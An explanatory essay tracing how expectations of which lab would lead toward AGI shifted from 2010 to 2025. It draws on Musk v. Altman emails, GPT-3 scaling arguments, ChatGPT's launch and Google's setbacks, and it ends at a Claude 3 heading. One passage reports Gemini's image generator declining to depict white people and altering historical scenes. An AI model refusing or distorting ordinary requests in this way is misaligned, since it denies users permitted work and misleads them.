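# How expectations of which lab leads toward AGI shifted, 2010 to 2025

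## Google and DeepMind as the expected winners, 2010 to 2016

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) used a looser one, AI that "can reason across a wide range of domains". A lab in this field is any organisation that develops advanced AI, whether a company, a nonprofit or a division of a larger firm.

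Informed opinion about which lab would be first to build AGI changed several times between 2010 and 2025. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were the early favourites, followed by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the end of 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were close together, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had cast doubt on the assumption that American labs would stay far ahead.

A lab can be said to lead because it has the best released model, the most talent and computing power (compute), or the highest chance of building AGI first. It may be ahead on one of these and behind on another. Before 2016, no lab had released a general-purpose model that outsiders could compare with a rival's, so anyone ranking the labs was judging their staff, money and prospects.

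The evidence for what people expected is uneven. Much of the best evidence is private email released through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of betraying its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are dated, and their senders did not expect the public to read them. But the senders usually wanted something from the recipient, and the parties to the lawsuit chose much of what was released. Press reports show what an outsider could learn at the time, including errors. Numerical forecasts would be the clearest evidence, but very few survive from these years. Testimony from 2025 and 2026 needs the most care, because the witnesses already knew what had happened since.

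### DeepMind and the Atari games

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game developer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He was chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He planned to draw on neuroscience and to train AI in games, which can stand in for real environments. In Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, a 2024 profile, he spoke of a "20 year plan" towards AGI that dated from the company's start.

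Few others were openly pursuing AGI. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had known DeepMind would have the field to itself "for about four or five years". He said this after DeepMind had succeeded, and he may remember his foresight as better than it was. DeepMind itself was discreet about its ambition. In January 2014 its website was a single page that described its work as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms".

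In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the result that made other researchers take notice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes neural networks trained to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The program received the screen pixels, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of available joystick moves. The researchers did not give it the rules or identify which pixels were a ball and which an enemy.

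It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the score. For every possible move the network estimated the total future reward that would follow, with distant points counting for less than near ones. Training rested on a consistency condition. The value of a move should equal, on average, the reward it earns at once plus the value of the best move available afterwards:

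Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the move, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards; s′ and a′ are the next situation and move. Whenever the network's estimates broke the condition, the training algorithm adjusted the network to shrink the error. At first, the program chose all its moves at random. The share of random moves fell steadily to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there for the rest of the ten million frames of training. For its other moves, the program chose the one it rated highest. It also stored the last million frames of experience and practised on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient and can make the estimates unstable.

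The team used the same design and settings for all seven games. The program beat every earlier method on six of them and an expert human player on three.

To specialists, the scores mattered less than the fact that DeepMind had made reinforcement learning work with neural networks, from raw pixels, on games that had little in common. Most earlier successes in reinforcement learning had depended on features that people designed by hand for each task. A program called TD-Gammon had taught itself superhuman backgammon some twenty years earlier, but similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and Mnih and colleagues described a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case. Other researchers had shown that reinforcement learning could become badly unstable when combined with neural networks, and most of the field had retreated to simpler methods. *Learning to Play* (2026),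 a textbook on the subject, still calls the step from pixels to actions "a major achievement". Tejas Kulkarni, a researcher who went to work at DeepMind, told Big Technology that he had thought, "This is the place to be."

The result was weaker evidence about AGI. The learning method carried over from one game to the next, but each game needed its own training run, and skill at Pong did not help in Breakout. A few Atari games stayed difficult for years, and *Learning to Play* gives 2020 as the date of success across a set of 57. But the Atari paper did draw talent to DeepMind at a time when the largest technology companies were trying to buy talent.

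### Google's purchase, as people read it in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and confirmed the deal without disclosing the price. The technology site Re/code reported $400 million, a figure Payne (2014) quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*. A day later, Kennedy (2014) gave more than $500 million in *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m*, while the news agency AFP (2014) cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Twelve years later, The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* still gave a range, of $400 million to $650 million.

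Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, according to Kennedy, and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the purchase himself. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way of acquiring talent, which is consistent with DeepMind having about 50 employees and no commercial product. Google paid roughly $8 million to $10 million per employee. The purchase was still modest by Google's standards, since that same winter it agreed to buy the thermostat maker Nest for $3.2 billion.

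Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, expected Google to use its AI hires to improve search results and make advertisements more relevant, and possibly for photo tagging and voice recognition. The arms race he described was commercial, with Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook as Google's competitors. He described the Atari paper in a few lines, as a glimpse of DeepMind's progress. Neither he nor Kennedy nor AFP mentioned AGI, or the term of the deal that pointed most directly towards it, which was Google's agreement to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. A reader of the business press in early 2014 could have concluded that Google was ahead in AI talent, but was unlikely to learn that anyone at DeepMind hoped to build a general intelligence.

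Musk took a different view. Kennedy listed among DeepMind's backers a fund that he credited to Peter Thiel and Musk. In November 2014, Musk posted a comment on Edge.org that soon disappeared. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. His access as an investor makes this worth more than an outsider's guess. But a program that played Atari games was weak evidence for such a short timetable, and nothing of the kind happened within five years.

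It is hard to say how many experts shared his opinion of DeepMind, because the well-known surveys of the period covered when human-level AI would arrive but not who would build it. The nearest thing to a list of contenders is Baum's 2017 survey, which identified 45 active AGI projects, most of them academic or corporate. All the larger ones were in the United States or an allied country. Baum compared the projects' goals and their attention to safety but did not poll anyone on their chances. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified many projects that the earlier search had missed. The evidence that DeepMind was the favourite therefore comes from what particular people wrote and did, above all those who set out to beat it.

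### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The remark implies that both men already saw Google as the likely winner. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages. By June the proposed mission was "to create the first general AI".

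Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He placed the conversation in 2015, but his comment on Edge.org shows that he was alarmed about DeepMind before then, so the quarrel can at most have strengthened an existing fear. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) also attributes OpenAI's founding largely to the wish to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis.

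The new lab's founders defined it in opposition to DeepMind. In November 2015 Musk suggested naming it "Freemind", to signal the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of court exhibits. The same month he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, by OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024). The $1 billion figure therefore reflects how large Musk thought a credible rival to Google had to look, rather than what OpenAI had to spend.

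OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would give everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. This was hearsay, and Altman was using it to justify raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, but he and his colleagues acted on it. Brockman wrote two months later that OpenAI had raised each founding salary by $100,000 the day after the launch, and had asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Google did fight to keep Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher and OpenAI's most prized recruit. Musk testified in 2025 that Page, Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him, and that Page never spoke to Musk again, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and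 the world's billionaires are terrified*.

On the afternoon of the launch, Musk wrote to the new staff: "We are outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". He added that they had right on their side and that he liked the odds.

How OpenAI's pay compared with its competitors' depended on the competitor. In a February 2016 message reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman listed what others were offering. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million. DeepMind had offered another founding member $250,000, though he thought he could easily have negotiated $300,000. OpenAI's founding team was by then earning $275,000. The fear of DeepMind had more to do with its existing staff and its parent company than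 with pay.

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He said it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%, which did not sound crazy to him given DeepMind's resources. OpenAI published the email during its dispute with him. It is the closest thing to a forecast about a named lab that survives from these years, but Musk did not define a "deep mind" or give a figure for any other lab. The email therefore shows how seriously he took DeepMind, but not how far ahead of other labs he thought it was. DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019, which does not refute an estimate of a little over 10% but does not support his urgency either. Musk may have deliberately set the figure high, since he also wrote in the email that it was far better to overestimate competitors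 than to underestimate them.

Sutskever's reply ten hours later was less enthusiastic. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He thought large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less. He added that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". If ideas were the bottleneck, the lab with the best researchers was the favourite, which in early 2016 suggested DeepMind. Musk reached the same conclusion three days later, writing that either OpenAI hired the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

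In another 2016 email that came to light through the trial, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind's people were "playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl", a television show of puppies playing. The Verge reported the email in May 2026, along with Brockman's testimony that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis.

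These messages may have been partly salesmanship, since nearly all of them came from people who were recruiting staff or raising money to compete with Google, and a frightening rival helps with both. Musk used the comparison with Google's spending to argue for a bigger headline figure, and Altman used the threat of counteroffers to argue for higher salaries. Musk gave his estimate of DeepMind's chances in an email urging his colleagues to hire faster. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reported that Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind who had reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' allegations about the lab "absolute rubbish" and wrote, "We were simply scientists." His objection counts heavily against the portrayal of Hassabis as a would-be ruler of the world, but it has less bearing on whether DeepMind was ahead.

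The emails are stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether OpenAI's founders believed DeepMind was ahead. Musk expressed the same worry to people he had no need to recruit for OpenAI. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, according to TechYes. He still thought so in 2018, when he was dismissing OpenAI's chances altogether. The founders' belief also cost them money in salaries, and Musk lost a friendship over it. They may have exaggerated DeepMind's chances to one another, but it is hard to conclude from the whole correspondence that they secretly thought another lab was ahead.

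### AlphaGo and the view from Microsoft

The expectation that DeepMind would lead the way to AGI spread more widely after March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program can win by checking every line of play. AlphaGo combined deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had done on Atari games, and mastered a game on which TD-Gammon's imitators had struggled. "That was the moment where people were like, okay, AGI is coming now," Kulkarni told Big Technology eight years later. OpenAI's founders already expected DeepMind to lead. Musk had estimated its chances a few weeks before the match, and Altman had sent his email about Google ten months before it.

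It was strong evidence that DeepMind could do what other labs could not, but it did not settle whether the same approach would lead to AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in pre-trial testimony in September 2025 that games suited this kind of research because they are "closed worlds" with a clear objective and a clear reward. Most intellectual work is not a closed world, and language, where Sutskever thought the field was doing badly, is far from one.

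Nadella also testified about how Google looked to Microsoft, a competitor that had no part in founding OpenAI. In the transcript PC Gamer quotes, he agreed with a lawyer's statement that Google had been "by far the dominant player" in machine learning in about 2015. He said Google had both DeepMind and Google Brain, the in-house research group that it would merge with DeepMind in 2023. Microsoft was following their work because neural networks showed promise for tasks such as translation. By September 2016, Microsoft was also discussing terms with OpenAI under which the lab would get $60 million of compute for $10 million.

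His answer has weaknesses as evidence. He was agreeing to a lawyer's wording ten years after the fact, in a case where Microsoft was a defendant, and he could not recall which of DeepMind's breakthroughs had come by then. He was also speaking of machine learning in general, so his answer supports only the view that Google led in talent and published research around 2015, which hardly anyone disputes. Musk and Altman had gone further on their own, inferring that the company with the strongest research staff was the most likely to build AGI.

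## How OpenAI went from written off to presumed leader, 2017 to 2023

### The case against OpenAI

Early in 2016 Sutskever told Musk that computing clusters mattered less than ideas and the people who produce them. He had largely reversed himself by 12 July 2017, when he wrote to Musk and Brockman that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He also estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which labs train neural networks, and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600.

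Sutskever had given his reasons in a June update, which OpenAI published in 2024. A large cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once but did little to speed up a single big one, so a university group could keep pace with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of GPUs. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He was asking for money and guessing at GPU counts that rivals kept private, so his figures may be well off. But even if he overestimated Google Brain's GPUs fivefold, Google still had more than thirty times as many as OpenAI.

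Musk received another unflattering comparison on 31 January 2018. It came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had left to run AI at Musk's car company, Tesla. ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, had just announced which papers it had accepted, and Karpathy passed on a count of submissions by institution. Google had submitted 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure, since some companies care less about publishing. Forty-two minutes later, Musk wrote to OpenAI's other leaders, "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google."

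Brockman replied that night, in a message reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so the count measured something it was not trying to do. He preferred to count working systems, and thought the two major demonstrations in five years were DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and OpenAI's program for one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. He was right about the papers, but the measure he preferred suited OpenAI, and he did not dispute the gap in compute. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course and wanted a "massive AI data center". He expected software advances to come from self-play, in which programs improve by competing with one another. Nobody in the exchange proposed large language models, which predict text, as the way to catch Google.

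An hour after Brockman's message, Karpathy sent Musk a more careful argument. He suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI, "and possibly even sufficient". He wrote that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that any lab could quickly copy another's published improvements, so OpenAI might be helping Google for free by publishing its work. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and Google's parent company Alphabet could easily afford more. OpenAI could not raise money on that scale as a nonprofit, and if it became a business, building a product would distract from research. Karpathy proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". He thought Apple or Amazon would be a poor fit, and he saw no other route to Google-scale capital within a decade.

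Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right", though he thought that even with Tesla the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small. Musk ran Tesla and the original sender worked there, so both had an interest in the conclusion. Musk left OpenAI's board that February. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that his "probability assessment of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind/Google" was 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." A few days later he added that OpenAI would "only get further behind", according to PC Gamer.

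### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft also doubted OpenAI's prospects at first. In January 2018, while consulting his executives about a computing discount Microsoft had granted the lab, Nadella told them he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026). He also wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI" breakthroughs. If Nadella was right, Musk was promoting the lab to outsiders in the same month that he told its leaders they were certain to fail. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough was near. He complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

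On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at "game-playing" stunts. The email is in a heavily redacted court exhibit, Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*. Scott was alarmed that the labs had turned the same infrastructure to language. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), even though Google had published the design. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft began, and had spent the resulting year putting BERT into its products and working on larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. "We are multiple years behind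 the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale," Scott wrote. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

Every concrete example in the unredacted passages of Scott's 2019 email to Nadella concerns Google, though *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) presented the email as evidence that both Google and OpenAI had frightened Microsoft. Scott grouped OpenAI with Google's labs for its ambition, a much weaker claim than calling it the leader. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI makes most sense as a way to catch up with Google by backing a lab that already knew how to use very large amounts of compute.

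Microsoft announced on 22 July 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company that March, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. OpenAI (2019) described a shared computing platform "which will scale to AGI", by which it meant a system that could master more fields to expert level than any one human. Dunn and Murray (2019), in *Microsoft Invests In Artificial General Intelligence*, called the deal a sign that Microsoft was "focused on the far future". Outsiders did not see it as a bet on the likely winner of a race.

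Musk's 0% forecast was conditional, and the condition changed, so OpenAI's later success does not refute it. But OpenAI became relevant on much less than the "billions per year immediately" he said it needed. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and some $10 billion of that came only after ChatGPT had succeeded. Until then, Microsoft's support had averaged less than $1 billion a year. Musk's unconditional prediction that OpenAI would only fall further behind was also wrong.

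The founders had shared Musk's diagnosis. According to OpenAI (2024), they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Karpathy's premise that compute would decide the outcome also held up well, but his conclusion that only Tesla could supply the money proved wrong within eighteen months. He had underestimated how much a large company that was itself behind Google might pay for a partner.

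### GPT-3 and the bet on scaling

OpenAI spent much of the new compute on language models. In December 2018 Altman had told Musk only that he hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" within a year. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, the model that changed specialists' view of the lab. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The two models had much the same design, based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017.

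GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of text across a large sample of the internet. To give it a task, a user wrote an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model continued the text without any change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a batch of them. The last score equalled or beat those of the best systems trained specially for the test that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. DeepMind's Atari program had needed a new training run for every game, whereas GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and unscrambling words after a single run. Brown and colleagues reported, however, that it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

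They also trained seven smaller versions and found that performance improved fairly smoothly with size. This supported the bet on scaling, the expectation that labs could improve models mainly by training larger ones on more data with more compute. The pseudonymous writer Gwern turned it into an argument about which lab would win in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He used a formula fitted to the GPT-3 results:

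L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and C is the compute used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for 24 hours). Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a tenth. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days and reached a loss of about 1.73. If the trend continued, a thousand times more compute would bring it to 1.24. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he gave GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in nats, a larger unit. The loss actually fell by closer to a quarter. The correction strengthens his case, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in loss than he thought, and the trend predicted another improvement of about that size from the next thousandfold increase in compute.

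The formula predicts errors in text, and getting from fewer errors to intelligence requires a separate argument. Gwern argued that a model first learns easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar. It then still makes errors like writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt, which it can remove only by learning something about the world. He admitted he had not found this convincing before GPT-3. He had thought a model might need more text than exists, or might keep memorising facts without learning to reason. He had also expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

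Google had the hardware, money and researchers to lead if he was right, but Gwern argued that "Google Brain & DeepMind do not believe in the scaling hypothesis" as Sutskever and his colleagues did. He thought Brain was too concerned with products, and that DeepMind expected to spend another decade or two building AGI by finding the right algorithm for each part of the brain in turn. OpenAI could not beat DeepMind at that, so it lost little by staking everything on scale. Cost was a poor explanation for Google's restraint. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, another essay from 2020, put GPT-3's cost at roughly $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development.

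Gwern inferred what Google's researchers believed from their published work and from the scorn for scaling that he saw on Twitter, without any inside knowledge. His best evidence was that by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had announced a comparable model even a tenth as large. Less than two years later he reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that Google Brain and DeepMind were both "prioritizing scaling", and listed half a dozen of their models. Google had been slow to pursue scaling, as he had said, but he was wrong that its labs were too set in their ways to change before it was too late.

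Other informed readers thought GPT-3 showed much less. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2, called it "just a bigger GPT-2" and the paper annoying. The blogger argued that GPT-2 had already shown that size brings surprising abilities, and that the new model still did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. One worked example helped on those tests, but more examples added little, whereas a system that was learning the task should have kept improving. In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist argued that enthusiasts expected the next increase in size to bring more intelligence because the last one had, so their case depended entirely on GPT-3 being meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

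Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2020 that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building "high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) reported that he relied on tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm, in which GPT-3 lost track of a patient's deadline and gave reckless mental health advice. He was right that GPT-3 was poor at conversation in 2020, but OpenAI had not yet trained it for that. Within about two years, one of GPT-3's successors was the most talked-about chatbot in the world.

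### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Microsoft's leadership saw OpenAI as a potential giant before the public knew much about it. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*, Nadella wrote in an internal email in April 2022 that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft. A month later, Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and that startups would produce the striking applications.

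On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website running a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained, using human ratings, to hold a conversation. Altman announced within a week that it had a million users. Reuters reported in early February that UBS analysts had used web traffic to estimate its January audience at 100 million people. Fortune's *Elon Musk history with ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2022) reported that on 3 December Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" and wrote that dangerously strong AI was not far off. Four years earlier he had put OpenAI's chances at zero. Fortune already expected a better successor in 2023.

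The New York Times reported on 21 December that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had redirected teams to work on AI products. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, announced in 2021 but not opened to the general public. CNBC had reported a week earlier that Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, justified this to staff by saying that such systems made things up, and that a company people trusted for accurate answers ran a greater "reputational risk" than a startup. The explanation was self-serving but plausible, because ChatGPT did make things up and Google's search business had more to lose.

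Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional example, Bard's answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Investors had good reason to worry about Google's advertising revenue, whatever they thought of its research, because Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology on 7 February. Many people still saw the drop as a verdict on Google's AI, although every chatbot of the time made such mistakes.

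OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, a week before Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom tenth for ChatGPT's original model. Gwern's forecast about timid companies had been correct for the half year that mattered most to OpenAI's reputation, but he later marked it as his most important wrong prediction because ChatGPT had panicked large tech companies into releasing their models.

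### Ahead, or only first to release?

Some people who followed the field in 2023 concluded from these months that OpenAI had overtaken Google in capability, because GPT-4 was the best model anyone could use and Bard was plainly worse. Others concluded that Google had only been slower to release its models. Google had invented the transformer, trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM by April 2022, and launched Bard on a reduced version of LaMDA. They therefore saw a comparison of Bard with GPT-4 as a comparison of what the two companies had chosen to release.

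The second reading explains late 2022 better than it explains the following spring. ChatGPT's success owed a lot to its easy interface and OpenAI's willingness to release it, and the model itself was a modest improvement on ones that developers could already pay to use. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026) credits ChatGPT's launch with making OpenAI a global leader, which is fair as an account of the company's fame. GPT-4 is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before releasing ChatGPT, so OpenAI too had been holding back its best work. If Google had an equally good model in reserve, it had strong reason to release it in March 2023, when its share price and search business were under threat. In May it released PaLM 2, which did not match GPT-4.

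OpenAI therefore led in released models and very probably in unreleased ones too. Google still owned more compute and had a larger research staff, the advantages that had made it the favourite in 2016. Anyone who then presumed that OpenAI would build AGI first was assuming that its lead in language models would last long enough to get it there.

An anonymous Google researcher disputed that assumption in an internal memo, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 4 May 2023. "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI," the researcher wrote, meaning that neither company had an advantage competitors could not easily copy. That February, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had shared its language model LLaMA with researchers. The model's parameters leaked, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it for a few hundred dollars or less and getting answers that looked close to ChatGPT's. If that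 continued, customers would have little reason to pay for a closed model.

Hassabis told The Verge in July that the memo was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions. He ran Google's newly merged AI labs, so he could hardly have agreed in public, but the memo's evidence was weaker than it looked. Developers had trained several of the cheap models on ChatGPT's own answers, and the models picked up its style more readily than its knowledge. Outsiders had shown that they could imitate a leading model soon after its release, but not yet that they could build a better one.

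## Anthropic's rise and Google's recovery, 2021 to 2025

### An offshoot of OpenAI

Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI, was the first lab to overtake GPT-4 in users' votes. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and the group that left with him and his sister Daniela had worked on GPT-3 and on the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and compute. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The disagreement dated from Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which paid for OpenAI's compute, according to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* (2023).

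In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million and called itself "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016, excluding compute, were about twice that amount. Anthropic raised another $580 million within a year, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023.

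In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained documents in which Anthropic proposed to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", because those models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. This forecast gave investors a reason to invest immediately, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately expected. It also surprised people who had understood that Anthropic meant to stay just behind the most capable models for safety reasons. The forecast is compatible with that aim if Anthropic wanted to keep level with OpenAI while newcomers fell behind, though "anyone" would normally cover more than newcomers.

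### Google merges its labs and stumbles

VentureBeat described DeepMind at the time as "missing from the discussion", with little news since before ChatGPT. Hassabis had told Time in January 2023 that DeepMind might release a chatbot called Sparrow to a limited group that year, and that it was right to be cautious.

On 20 April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis announced that Google would combine DeepMind with Google Brain. Google presented the merger as a way to speed up its progress, but the press treated it as an admission of weakness. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Google's management evidently thought that it could no longer run the two labs separately.

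The merged lab's first major model, Gemini, appeared in December 2023. Google reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, but did not release it until February 2024. A promotional video seemed to show Gemini responding to speech and live footage, but Google soon had to admit that its staff had used still images and written prompts. After Bard's error about the telescope, many observers were reluctant to trust Google's demonstrations.

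A worse embarrassment followed within weeks, when Gemini's image generator sometimes declined to depict white people and added women or people of colour to pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. Google suspended the feature in February 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Pichai told staff that the responses were unacceptable and promised structural changes, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024). TheWrap called the episode the worst moment of his tenure and reported that more people than ever wanted him out. They included Ben Thompson, a usually restrained technology analyst, who wrote in Stratechery that Google's conduct reeked of "abject timidity" even on the kindest interpretation.

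These critics had good evidence that Google was bad at testing and releasing products, but much less that it could not build strong models. A week before the suspension, Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, compared with 200,000 for Anthropic's best model of the following month. But a company that could not release its research safely might lose anyway, and Google did not dispel that worry in the spring, when its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks.

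### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

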